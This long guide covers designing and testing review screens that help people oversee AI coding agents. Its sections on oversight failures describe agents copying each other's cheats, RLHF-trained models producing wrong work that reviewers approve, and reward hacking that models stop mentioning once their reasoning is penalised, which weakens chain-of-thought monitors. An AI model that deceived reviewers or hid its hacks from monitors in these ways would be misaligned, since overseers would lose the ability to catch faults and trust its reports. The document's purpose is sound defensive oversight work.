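Participants from similar jobs may also bring the wrong habits. An engineer used to servers, which don't teach each other to fail, may look for the wrong signs. To get more out of a small number of participants, the analyst can show each group what the previous one produced. Cook and Smallman (2013) used this approach for *Human-centered command and control of future autonomous systems*. They interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems in four groups and used the results and materials from one group to inform the next interviews.

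For larger projects, Militello describes integrated cognitive analysis, which combines several of these methods. The US Army wanted to know how many crew members its future helicopters would need and what the automation should do. Sushereba, Militello and colleagues explain in *Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft* that the aircraft were to be a new family with advanced technology and new capabilities. The team used interviews, an analysis of the work and computer models to develop design concepts, then evaluated and refined them in several rounds. The interviews kept the models from oversimplifying the missions, and the work analysis helped connect individual pilots' difficulties with the design of the whole system.

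After nine months, the team advised the Army to keep full crews for complex attack and reconnaissance missions. Smaller crews would probably be feasible for predictable missions such as resupply. NASA later adapted the method to make crewing recommendations for Mars missions. Militello thinks the method's main drawback is the amount of labour it takes. Both sets of recommendations concern missions that nobody had flown, so they can't yet be compared with how real crews perform.

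Dekker and Woods also found a reason supervisors may not improve much with experience. If they step in early, nothing goes wrong, and they never learn whether they needed to. A close call makes them step in sooner, and a quiet period makes them relax again. A supervisor at the shop who always isolated suspect agents at once would never learn whether the isolation was necessary. To find out, someone has to let an agent carry on, preferably in a copy of the system that can't affect customers.

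### Creating experts and then interviewing them

The shop could also use recordings from such a copy to train the experts it lacks. People can become good at judging AI outputs fairly quickly when they know the right answers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked people to read 300 articles, decide whether a person or an AI model had written each one, and explain why. Those who often used AI models for writing did very well without special training. The majority vote of five of them misjudged only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI-written ones by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human.

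These readers had presumably learned from using AI models themselves, since a person who asks a model for a paragraph knows the model wrote it. Frequent use doesn't provide this kind of feedback for every task. In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, experience with coding agents had no detectable association with catching silent defects, and a developer who overlooks such a defect usually isn't told.

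The readers' explanations contained usable cues, including particular words that AI models overuse and broader qualities such as formality, originality and clarity. An analyst could build a screen that highlights those words, but they may be the first thing to change in a new model. People can also be wrong about how they make judgements, so the analyst would need to check each cue against the known answers.

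The shop runs the agents in the copied system, records everything, and has developers examine the finished programs closely to establish which agents cheated. Twenty staff then watch the recordings. At several points in each one, they choose which agents to inspect and immediately learn whether those agents had cheated. After the staff have practised for a few weeks, the analyst tests them on new recordings and interviews the best performers, using the knowledge audit and the simulation interview. The analyst also interviews a few people who didn't improve, for contrast.

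The analyst has to rule out luck before calling anyone an expert. Suppose the test has 20 agents, half of which cheated, and nobody has learned to spot the cheating. Someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If 20 people guess, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 34% (1 − 0.9793²⁰). The best performers should therefore take a second test with different recordings before the analyst spends hours asking how they do it.

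This is the only one of the four approaches that gets its cues from people who have shown they can do the task. It is also likely to take the longest, and it depends on cheats that the developers found. If some agents cheated well enough to escape the close examination, the trainees will learn to treat those agents as honest. The shop also has to make new recordings when it changes the agents, since the changed agents may cheat differently.

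If nobody improves after a fair amount of practice, the recordings may contain no cues that a person could use in the time available. In that case a better screen wouldn't help much, and the shop would do better to change the job, for example by preventing agents from reading each other's submissions or by giving each supervisor 20 agents instead of 200.

Suppose instead that three people do well on both tests. All three look first at agents that submit their work unusually soon after reading someone else's. The analyst can now write a requirement in the same form as those for the billing screen, with an extra entry for the evidence behind it:

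| Entry | Requirement: possible copied cheats |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The analysis of functions identified the need to know who has read a cheat. Three trained supervisors used the time between reading and submitting. |
| Decision | Which agents should I inspect next? |
| Cues | Whether the agent has read a known cheat, and how soon afterwards it submitted its work. |
| Where to obtain them | The log of submissions that each agent opened, and the times of its own submissions. |
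| Display | A list of agents that have read a known cheat, with the quickest to submit at the top. Below it, five agents chosen at random from the rest of the team. |
| What the supervisor can do next | Inspect the agent's code, hold back its submissions, or pause it. |
| How to test the requirement | Replay new recordings with and without the list. Count the cheats found and the honest agents held back. |

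The five random agents are there because the list is empty until somebody finds the first cheat. The supervisor also learns from them how honest work normally looks, and how often agents cheat without having read a known cheat. If the shop has a developer examine these agents' programs afterwards and tells the supervisor the result, the supervisor will gradually gain practised judgement, and the analyst will have someone to interview when the screen needs revising.

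## When the output is beyond the reviewer or shaped to win approval

A cue can be sound when the analyst records it and stop working later. Unlike averted eyes as a sign of lying, which never worked, such a cue once helped reviewers find real faults. It can fail for three reasons:

- *Training removes the sign and leaves the fault.* If people's approval shapes an agent's training, the agent may stop writing the untidy code that made reviewers suspicious, while the bills stay wrong.
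- *A new model makes different mistakes.* The shop's next agent may handle refunds correctly but convert foreign currencies at the wrong rate, so a reviewer who looks for refunds finds nothing.
- *The output is beyond the reviewer.* A gap in a new mathematical proof, or in the record of an agent's work over several days, may be in plain view, but the reviewer can't tell that it matters.

Past outputs with known outcomes can help the analyst tell these apart. Suppose 20 of the old agent's last 200 changes were faulty, and 15 of the 20 contained a particular cue. If the new agent makes the same 20 mistakes but only 3 contain the cue, reviewers can no longer rely on it to find most of them. If the 20 mistakes are of new kinds, reviewers need new cues. If 15 still contain the cue and reviewers notice it but approve the changes anyway, they need help with the judgement itself.

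### When training removes the sign of a fault

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. The developers want correct answers, but this training rewards answers that look correct to the raters.

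In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects reviewers' judgments of its outputs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about a long passage. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The reviewers saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs from the trained model, although these were hardly more often correct.

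| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward learned from ratings of similar answers | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing simple tests | 31.3% and 45.7% | A rise of 18.3 points |

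The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to harder questions.

The programming result is the most relevant to the shop. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward correlated with a student's verdict almost as closely as two students' verdicts did with each other (0.59 versus 0.63). After training, the model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some incorrect programs passed every test the students wrote.

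If an analyst had interviewed the students before the training, the students would probably have named those common errors as cues and simple tests as a strategy. Both answers would have accurately described what worked at the time.

The models were small by today's standards and the reviewers had little time, so the effect may not be the same size for a developer who has an afternoon to review a current agent's work. The programming reward also only approximated human approval. Still, the experiment gives the shop a reason to ask its supplier whether reviewers' decisions to accept or reject changes become training data. If they do, any cue on the screen may gradually become less useful, and the specification should record that risk beside each cue.

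A cue that is the fault itself, such as a wrong total, is safer to rely on than one that accompanies the fault, such as untidy code. Training can make bad code tidy without fixing it, but it can't correct the total without correcting the bill. Reviewers still have to try a charge that exposes the wrong total, and the students' simple tests often failed to do this. The screen could offer awkward charges from the shop's own records, such as a partial refund in a later month, so that reviewers don't have to invent them.

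### Screens that rely on the AI's stated reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a screen can show this text to the reviewer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the method might be fragile.

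In October 2026, Google described a case of this fragility. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report. Over the run:

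- words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions;
- the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A supervisor whose screen counted the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour became somewhat more common. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

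The figures also help show how much reassurance a reviewer can take from reasoning that mentions no hack. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain a hack, and the model never mentions a hack it hasn't taken. At the rates from the start of the run, about 1% of the solutions with no mention would contain a hack. At the rates from the end, about 4% would. That is still below the overall rate of 10%, so the lack of a mention would offer some reassurance, but much less than before, and the reviewer would see no change on the screen.

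*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, describes several accidents at Anthropic like Google's and speculates that many teams were building training tasks with nobody responsible for checking them all. Avoiding such accidents may not be enough, because *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found in experiments with a small model that penalizing only the final answer could also change the written reasoning.

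Other changes to a model can weaken the cue too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that stronger base models and some architecture changes let models do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think this has already happened with OpenAI's Astra model. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own testing that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

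A screen should therefore use the agent's stated reasoning only to flag possible problems. If the agent writes that it will leave refunds for later, the screen should highlight that sentence, because it gives the reviewer a good reason to look at refunds. If the agent writes nothing of the kind, the screen shouldn't display a green mark or the words "no concerns found". The reviewer should also be able to approve or reject a change using only the logged actions and the function's results, so that the review still works if a new model writes less.

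### Critiques, debate and splitting the task

If an output is beyond the reviewer, a clearer display of it won't help much. Researchers have instead looked for ways to replace the hard question with an easier one:

| Aid | How it works | What the reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Another model lists possible faults in the output. | Is this objection correct? |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposing answers. | Whose argument holds up? |
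| Splitting the task | The team divides the output into smaller claims. | Is each claim true, and do the claims cover the whole? |
| Machine-checked proof | A computer checks every logical step. | Is the proved statement the one we wanted? |

A critique can help because confirming a fault is usually easier than finding it. A reviewer who reads "no line creates a credit" can check that in a minute. But the reviewer gets no warning of faults the critic overlooks. Wrong objections also waste time and can lead the reviewer to reject a sound output.

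In a debate, a second AI model answers the first one's argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Reading a debate between two AI models raised their accuracy by 6.9%, whereas consulting a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. A screen that shows a reviewer a critique should probably also show a reply to it.

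*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what people believed beforehand, to avoid crediting debate with answers they already knew. Accuracy on the main questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028), so people were still wrong about 42% of the time. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0). People who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, which suggests that a screen could send less confident verdicts to a second reviewer.

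Replacing the human judge with a model gives mixed results. In the same study, without the adjustment for earlier beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

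None of these aids removes the underlying difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared oversight in four games. At a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

Splitting the task works best when somebody has already listed the parts. When a debtor doesn't respond, a court may rule for the creditor by default if the claim meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 204 participants checked seven such requirements, including the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. With an AI assistant, people were more accurate and efficient overall, and the share of valid cases or faults they identified fell for only one requirement. The largest gains came where the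 assistant alone was much better than people. Some participants relied on it too much, but they still caught most of its mistakes. The study compared people with and without the assistant, so it can't show how much the splitting itself helped.

A long agent run has no such list. Suppose an agent spends three days rewriting five of the shop's billing programs. A reviewer could check each program separately and find that it credits refunds correctly, yet two of the programs might credit the same refund. The screen therefore needs to show which claims are about how the parts work together, and which parts of the run no claim covers.

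### What people check after a computer has checked the proof

A formal proof replaces the reviewer's judgement of an argument with a mechanical check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Because this check takes so many steps, people generally do it with software such as Lean.

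In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave an outside committee of five experts a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a theory of particle physics, exists in a mathematically precise sense. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that there were also 1,147 pages of other material, which the committee planned to release after the Lean version. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that they compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. The committee didn't need to recheck each logical step.

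Douglas and colleagues later reported that this comparison had shown the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work its construction relies on, a fault that proof checkers don't test for.

An error in a statement can be easy to overlook. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and any *n* of at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but the checker would reject any attempted proof. A true statement that is too weak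 is more dangerous because its proof passes the checker.

According to the Xena blog, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume the main theorem had been checked. Working out what a formal statement means can also take a lot of reading. In one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, the file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code. Only about 5,600 of these contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Even so, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups.

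The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose the agent supplies a proof that "the total on every bill equals the sum of the approved charges". For the customer with an approved charge of $100 and a refunded charge of $40, a function that ignored refunds would return $100, which satisfies the theorem. But the shop's rules say that the bill must also show the refunded charge and an equal credit, so the function would be wrong even though the proof was valid. The person in charge of billing could notice this by reading the one-sentence theorem, without understanding the proof.

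### What task analysis can still specify

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and some people do this well. Once an analyst has tested their judgement on statements with known errors, the knowledge audit works much as it does for billing. The misstated version of Fermat's theorem would be a good example for an expert to give. The cue is that Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the strategy is to try very simple values. A novice would recognise the famous theorem and stop reading. The committee's stronger tests suggest another strategy, which is to write down what else must be true if the definitions are right and check whether the submission establishes it.

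From such answers, the analyst can write a requirement:

| Entry | Requirement: the meaning of a proved statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Does the computer-checked statement support the claim that the agent or its developer makes? |
| Cues | The formal statement, the claim in ordinary words, and the definitions that the statement uses. |
| Where to obtain them | The proof files and the accompanying paper. A program can list the definitions. |
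| Display | The statement and the claim side by side. Below them, each definition with the name of the person who checked it and the date, or "not checked". |
| What the reviewer can do next | Try simple values, add a stronger test, or send a definition to a specialist. |
| How to test the requirement | Mix sound statements with some that are false or too weak. Count the faults caught and the mistaken objections, with and without the display. |

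The same approach works for critiques and debates, where the analyst can ask how skilled reviewers tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one. If nobody has shown that reviewers can do this, the analyst needs the methods for tasks without experts.

The date beside each definition matters because a check can become outdated. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes a project that connected two large collections of Lean code. Someone had to judge whether the formal statements expressed the intended mathematics, and whether they would keep that meaning as the collections changed. Guu warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked. The screen should therefore reset a definition's label to "not checked" whenever someone changes the definition or anything it depends on.

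Cues about the agent's habits need rechecking with every new model, and occasionally in between, because a supplier may update a model without announcing it.

Repeating every interview for each model would take too long, but repeating the comparison of cues with outcomes is quicker. The shop can keep a set of past requests, give them to the new agent, and find out which of its changes are faulty. Developers must do this without relying on the cues under test, or they will find only the faults that those cues reveal. For example, they could compare each function's results with several months of correct bills. If altering unrelated files no longer distinguishes faulty changes from sound ones, the designer can remove that cue from the screen. If several faults share no cue that the screen displays, the analyst should take them back to the reviewers as new scenarios.

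## Testing whether the screen helps reviewers catch errors

Each requirement for the billing screen is a hypothesis. The first is that developers will catch more faulty functions if they see every charge status beside its tests. The interviews make this plausible, but developers might ignore the list, or rely on it so heavily that they stop reading the code. To find out, the shop has to give developers changes it knows to be faulty or sound, and compare their verdicts on the old screen and the new one.

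### Why satisfaction, confidence and time can mislead

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A screen can please its users without doing either.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new screen for reviewing a web-browsing agent's answers. The old screen showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The new one added the agent's assumptions and a list of the task's requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged four answers on each screen, two of which were wrong.

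Participants liked the new features. When they caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the old one. Their average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. But accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The gain seems to have come from the correct answers, because participants objected to two of these with the old screen and none with the new one.

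Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82. The green ticks may have contributed, because the screen ticked a requirement whenever the agent's own account implied it had been met. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement, but a company that measured only satisfaction, confidence and speed would have considered the screen a success.

Review time is hard to interpret because a short review can mean that the developer found the fault easily or hardly looked. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent longer on the silent defects they fixed than on those they missed. The colorectal screening application improved clinicians' comprehension, but that doesn't prove it helped them detect errors.

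### Running a test with planted errors

A planted error is a known fault that a tester puts into a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. For the billing screen, the analyst could run the test like this:

1. Write down the expected improvement, and the smallest one that would justify the cost of the screen.
2. Collect faulty and sound changes that the agent really produced. Include some faults that no requirement covers, such as a wrong exchange rate, and some sound changes that look suspicious.
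3. Have a second person check the sound changes, because an undiscovered fault would make a correct objection look like a false alarm.
4. Recruit developers like those who will do the job, including newcomers. Leave out anyone who discussed these faults in an interview.
5. Let everyone practise on both screens. Then give each developer half of the changes on the old screen and half on the new one, and swap the halves for the next developer. Vary which screen comes first.
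6. Allow the usual time for a review. Say that some changes may be faulty, but not how many.
7. For each change, record the verdict, the reason for it and the time taken.

A developer may send back a faulty function only because it's long. The analyst should therefore report both how many faulty changes developers sent back and how often they named the actual fault.

The order of the changes can also affect the results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A test that opened with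 an obvious fault would probably make developers more alert and make both screens look better than they are.

### Better discrimination or more suspicion

Suppose that developers using the old screen catch 39% of the faults and object to 10% of the sound changes. The 39% is the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent defects, and the other figures in this example are illustrative. The shop tries two new screens, A and B.

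Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from the readiness to object. The measure of ability is sensitivity, or *d′* ("d prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, and a rate of 84% becomes about 1. A developer who objects to faulty and sound changes equally often has a *d′* of 0.

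| Screen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Calculation | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 39% | 10% | −0.28 − (−1.28) | about 1.0 |
| New screen A | 60% | 25% | 0.25 − (−0.67) | about 0.9 |
| New screen B | 60% | 10% | 0.25 − (−1.28) | about 1.5 |

With screen A, developers catch many more faults because they are more suspicious, but they are no better at telling faults from sound work. The shop could probably have achieved the same result by telling them to object more readily. With screen B, developers do get better at telling the two apart.

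Overall accuracy would hide this difference. If half of the test changes are faulty, accuracy is 64.5% on the old screen and 67.5% on screen A, so A looks slightly better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studied AI models as overseers, notes that better discrimination and greater suspicion have opposite implications for design. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), measuring how often people agree with the AI system also fails to reveal such a shift.

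If a developer catches all ten faults in a test, the hit rate is 100% and its *z* is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults. Ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The same correction works for false alarms.

The test mixes faulty and sound changes fairly evenly, but in daily work perhaps only 5% of changes are faulty. If the rates stayed the same, 1,000 changes would produce these results:

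| Screen | Faults caught, out of 50 | Mistaken objections, out of 950 sound changes | Share of objections that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | about 20 | 95 | 83% |
| New screen A | 30 | about 238 | 89% |
| New screen B | 30 | 95 | 76% |

About three in four objections are mistaken even on the better screen, because there are 19 sound changes for every faulty one. Reviewers using screen A catch about 10 more faults than those using the old screen, but they also raise about 143 more mistaken objections, or roughly 14 for each extra fault caught. Screen A is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fault costs the shop more than 14 times as much as a mistaken objection.

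The shop can use the same reasoning to decide how suspicious its developers should be. The best threshold is the ratio of sound to faulty changes, divided by how many times worse a miss is than a mistaken objection. If there are 19 sound changes for every faulty one and a miss is ten times worse, the threshold is 19 ÷ 10, or 1.9. Developers should then object when what they see is at least 1.9 times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. Nobody can apply this rule exactly, but it shows why a team that reviews refunds should object more readily than one that reviews button colours.

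### How many reviews the test needs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of observations that each group needs when a study compares two proportions, *p₁* and *p₂*, whose average is *p̄*:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For a rise in the hit rate from 39% to 60%, *p̄* is 49.5% and the formula gives (1.386 + 0.581)² ÷ 0.0441, or 88. The shop therefore needs about 90 independent reviews of faulty changes on each screen. It also needs about 100 reviews of sound changes per screen to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to 25%.

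Reviews by the same developer aren't independent, because a careful developer tends to do well on all of them. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual adjustment, which is to multiply the sample size by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1). Here *m* is the number of reviews by each developer, and *ρ*, usually between 0 and 0.20, measures how alike one developer's results are. If each developer reviews ten faulty changes and *ρ* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. For each screen, the shop then needs about 167 reviews of faulty changes, which takes 17 developers.

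That calculation assumes a separate group of developers for each screen. If every developer uses both, many of the differences between people cancel out, and fewer developers may be enough. The shop still needs a good variety of faults, because some are much harder to catch than others, as in Dissanayake's experiment. With only two or three faults, the results would depend more on which faults were chosen than on the screen.

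A small software company may not have enough developers for a conclusive test. Hickey and colleagues suggest working out what the largest feasible sample could detect. With 40 independent reviews of faulty changes per screen, the chance of detecting a rise from 39% to 60% in the share of faults caught is only about 47%, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the screens perform equally well. The company could pool its results with another company's, or use the small test mainly to see how developers miss faults.

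### Why people miss rare faults

The hit rate may also fall when faults are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

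The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in daily work and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in daily work and 27% in the laboratory, though this difference could be due to chance. The images came with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas, so this aid did not remove the effect. The two settings differed in other ways, but carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists believed the cases in their daily work came from real patients.

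Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It also appears in simpler tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, people become less willing to call a doubtful case a target, and they may stop searching sooner.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed an average of 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven people missed even more. At the shop, if three developers each had a 39% chance of catching a fault, a majority of them would catch it only about 34% of the time, even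 if their mistakes were independent.

All these studies used images, and the effect may be larger or smaller for code, which people read and reason about. Still, the shop shouldn't expect the hit rate from a test with many faulty changes to hold in daily work. The comparison between the screens is more trustworthy if both were tested with the same share of faulty changes.

### Planting errors in daily work

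To measure the hit rate under normal conditions, the shop can plant a few known changes among the real ones, as Evans and colleagues did. If ten developers each receive one faulty change a fortnight, the shop will have 130 results after six months. It should also plant some sound changes, because the outcome of a real change may stay unknown for months. Developers should know that some changes are planted, and the software must stop anyone from merging a planted fault into the shop's main code.

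Airport software already projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, and tells the security officer immediately after a correct detection that the threat was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system, and that it also serves to identify officers who detect too few threats. The paper warns that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. A developer could likewise learn to spot a planted change by an old date or an unfamiliar file name.

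Planted errors can also work as training. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search among Ls for a T that was rarely present. When the researchers scattered extra searches through the task that always contained a T and were followed by feedback, the students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms.

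In a second experiment, the students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students found more Ts but no more Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. The share of searches with a target in which students never looked at it fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but students were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it. If the shop plants only missing refunds, developers may get better at finding missing refunds but continue to overlook wrong exchange rates. The shop should therefore plant a variety of faults and update them when the agent starts making new ones.

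Other studies found an increase in false alarms. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells through an app. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on those. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among them from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but mislabelled more healthy ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. Blood cells can be ambiguous even when someone looks right at them, unlike Ts and Ls. Code is often ambiguous too, so the shop should expect some extra false alarms and count them.

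It's best to keep the results out of developers' performance reviews, because a developer who could be reprimanded for missing a planted fault has a good reason to object to everything.

### A three-month study of tutors

A one-afternoon test can't show what happens once the work becomes routine. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

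In the first workshop, tutors described the work as repetitive, and most of them couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a way to save a conversation for later;
- an inbox with comments on the tutor's feedback;
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors;
- a way to send messages to students;
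- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback.

The tutors most valued the filter and the sharing page. Between the workshops, ratings of mastery, which covers understanding the task and seeing its effects, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. But only one tutor rated the work as more connected to other people than before, while the others rated it the same or lower. The tutors also still doubted that their feedback mattered. They had only about three weeks with the new features, at a busy time of the semester, and the study had no comparison group.

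Faas and colleagues measured how the tutors experienced the work but did not count the errors they caught. A popular feature could even lead tutors to catch fewer errors. For example, tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, but serious errors may well occur in dull ones.

Errors would also have been hard to count, because the tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. The researchers point out that measuring error detection requires a fixed standard for what counts as an error, set by someone other than the interface designer. The shop's billing rules provide such a standard. For a task like reviewing the tone of an agent's emails to customers, the shop would have to agree on a standard before planting any errors.

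The study is also a good reason to keep measuring after launch. If developers catch a smaller share of planted errors over several months while the agent and the faults stay the same, boredom is a likely cause. Telling developers what happened to their objections might then help more than adding another panel to the screen.

### Deciding what to change

If hits rise and false alarms don't, the shop can adopt the screen. Otherwise, the analyst should replay some of the reviews and ask the developers what they noticed, as in the simulation interview.

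The analyst should go back to the *display* if developers overlooked a cue that was on the screen, or saw it and misunderstood it. Perhaps they never scrolled down to the list of missing tests, or thought "No test" meant a status didn't need one. Wording can matter, and *The message matters* reports that changes to a computer aid's recommendations affect how well people detect rare cancers. A new layout or a clearer label may be enough, and the analyst can try it on a few developers before repeating the full test.

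Other results are reasons to return to the interviews. If hits and false alarms both rise, as with screen A, developers may be using a cue that is about as common in sound changes as in faulty ones. The analyst should check that cue against the outcomes of past changes again, and ask good reviewers when they ignore it. The analyst should also do more interviews if developers catch the faults that the requirements cover but miss the exchange rates. If some developers catch those as well, the analyst should find out how.

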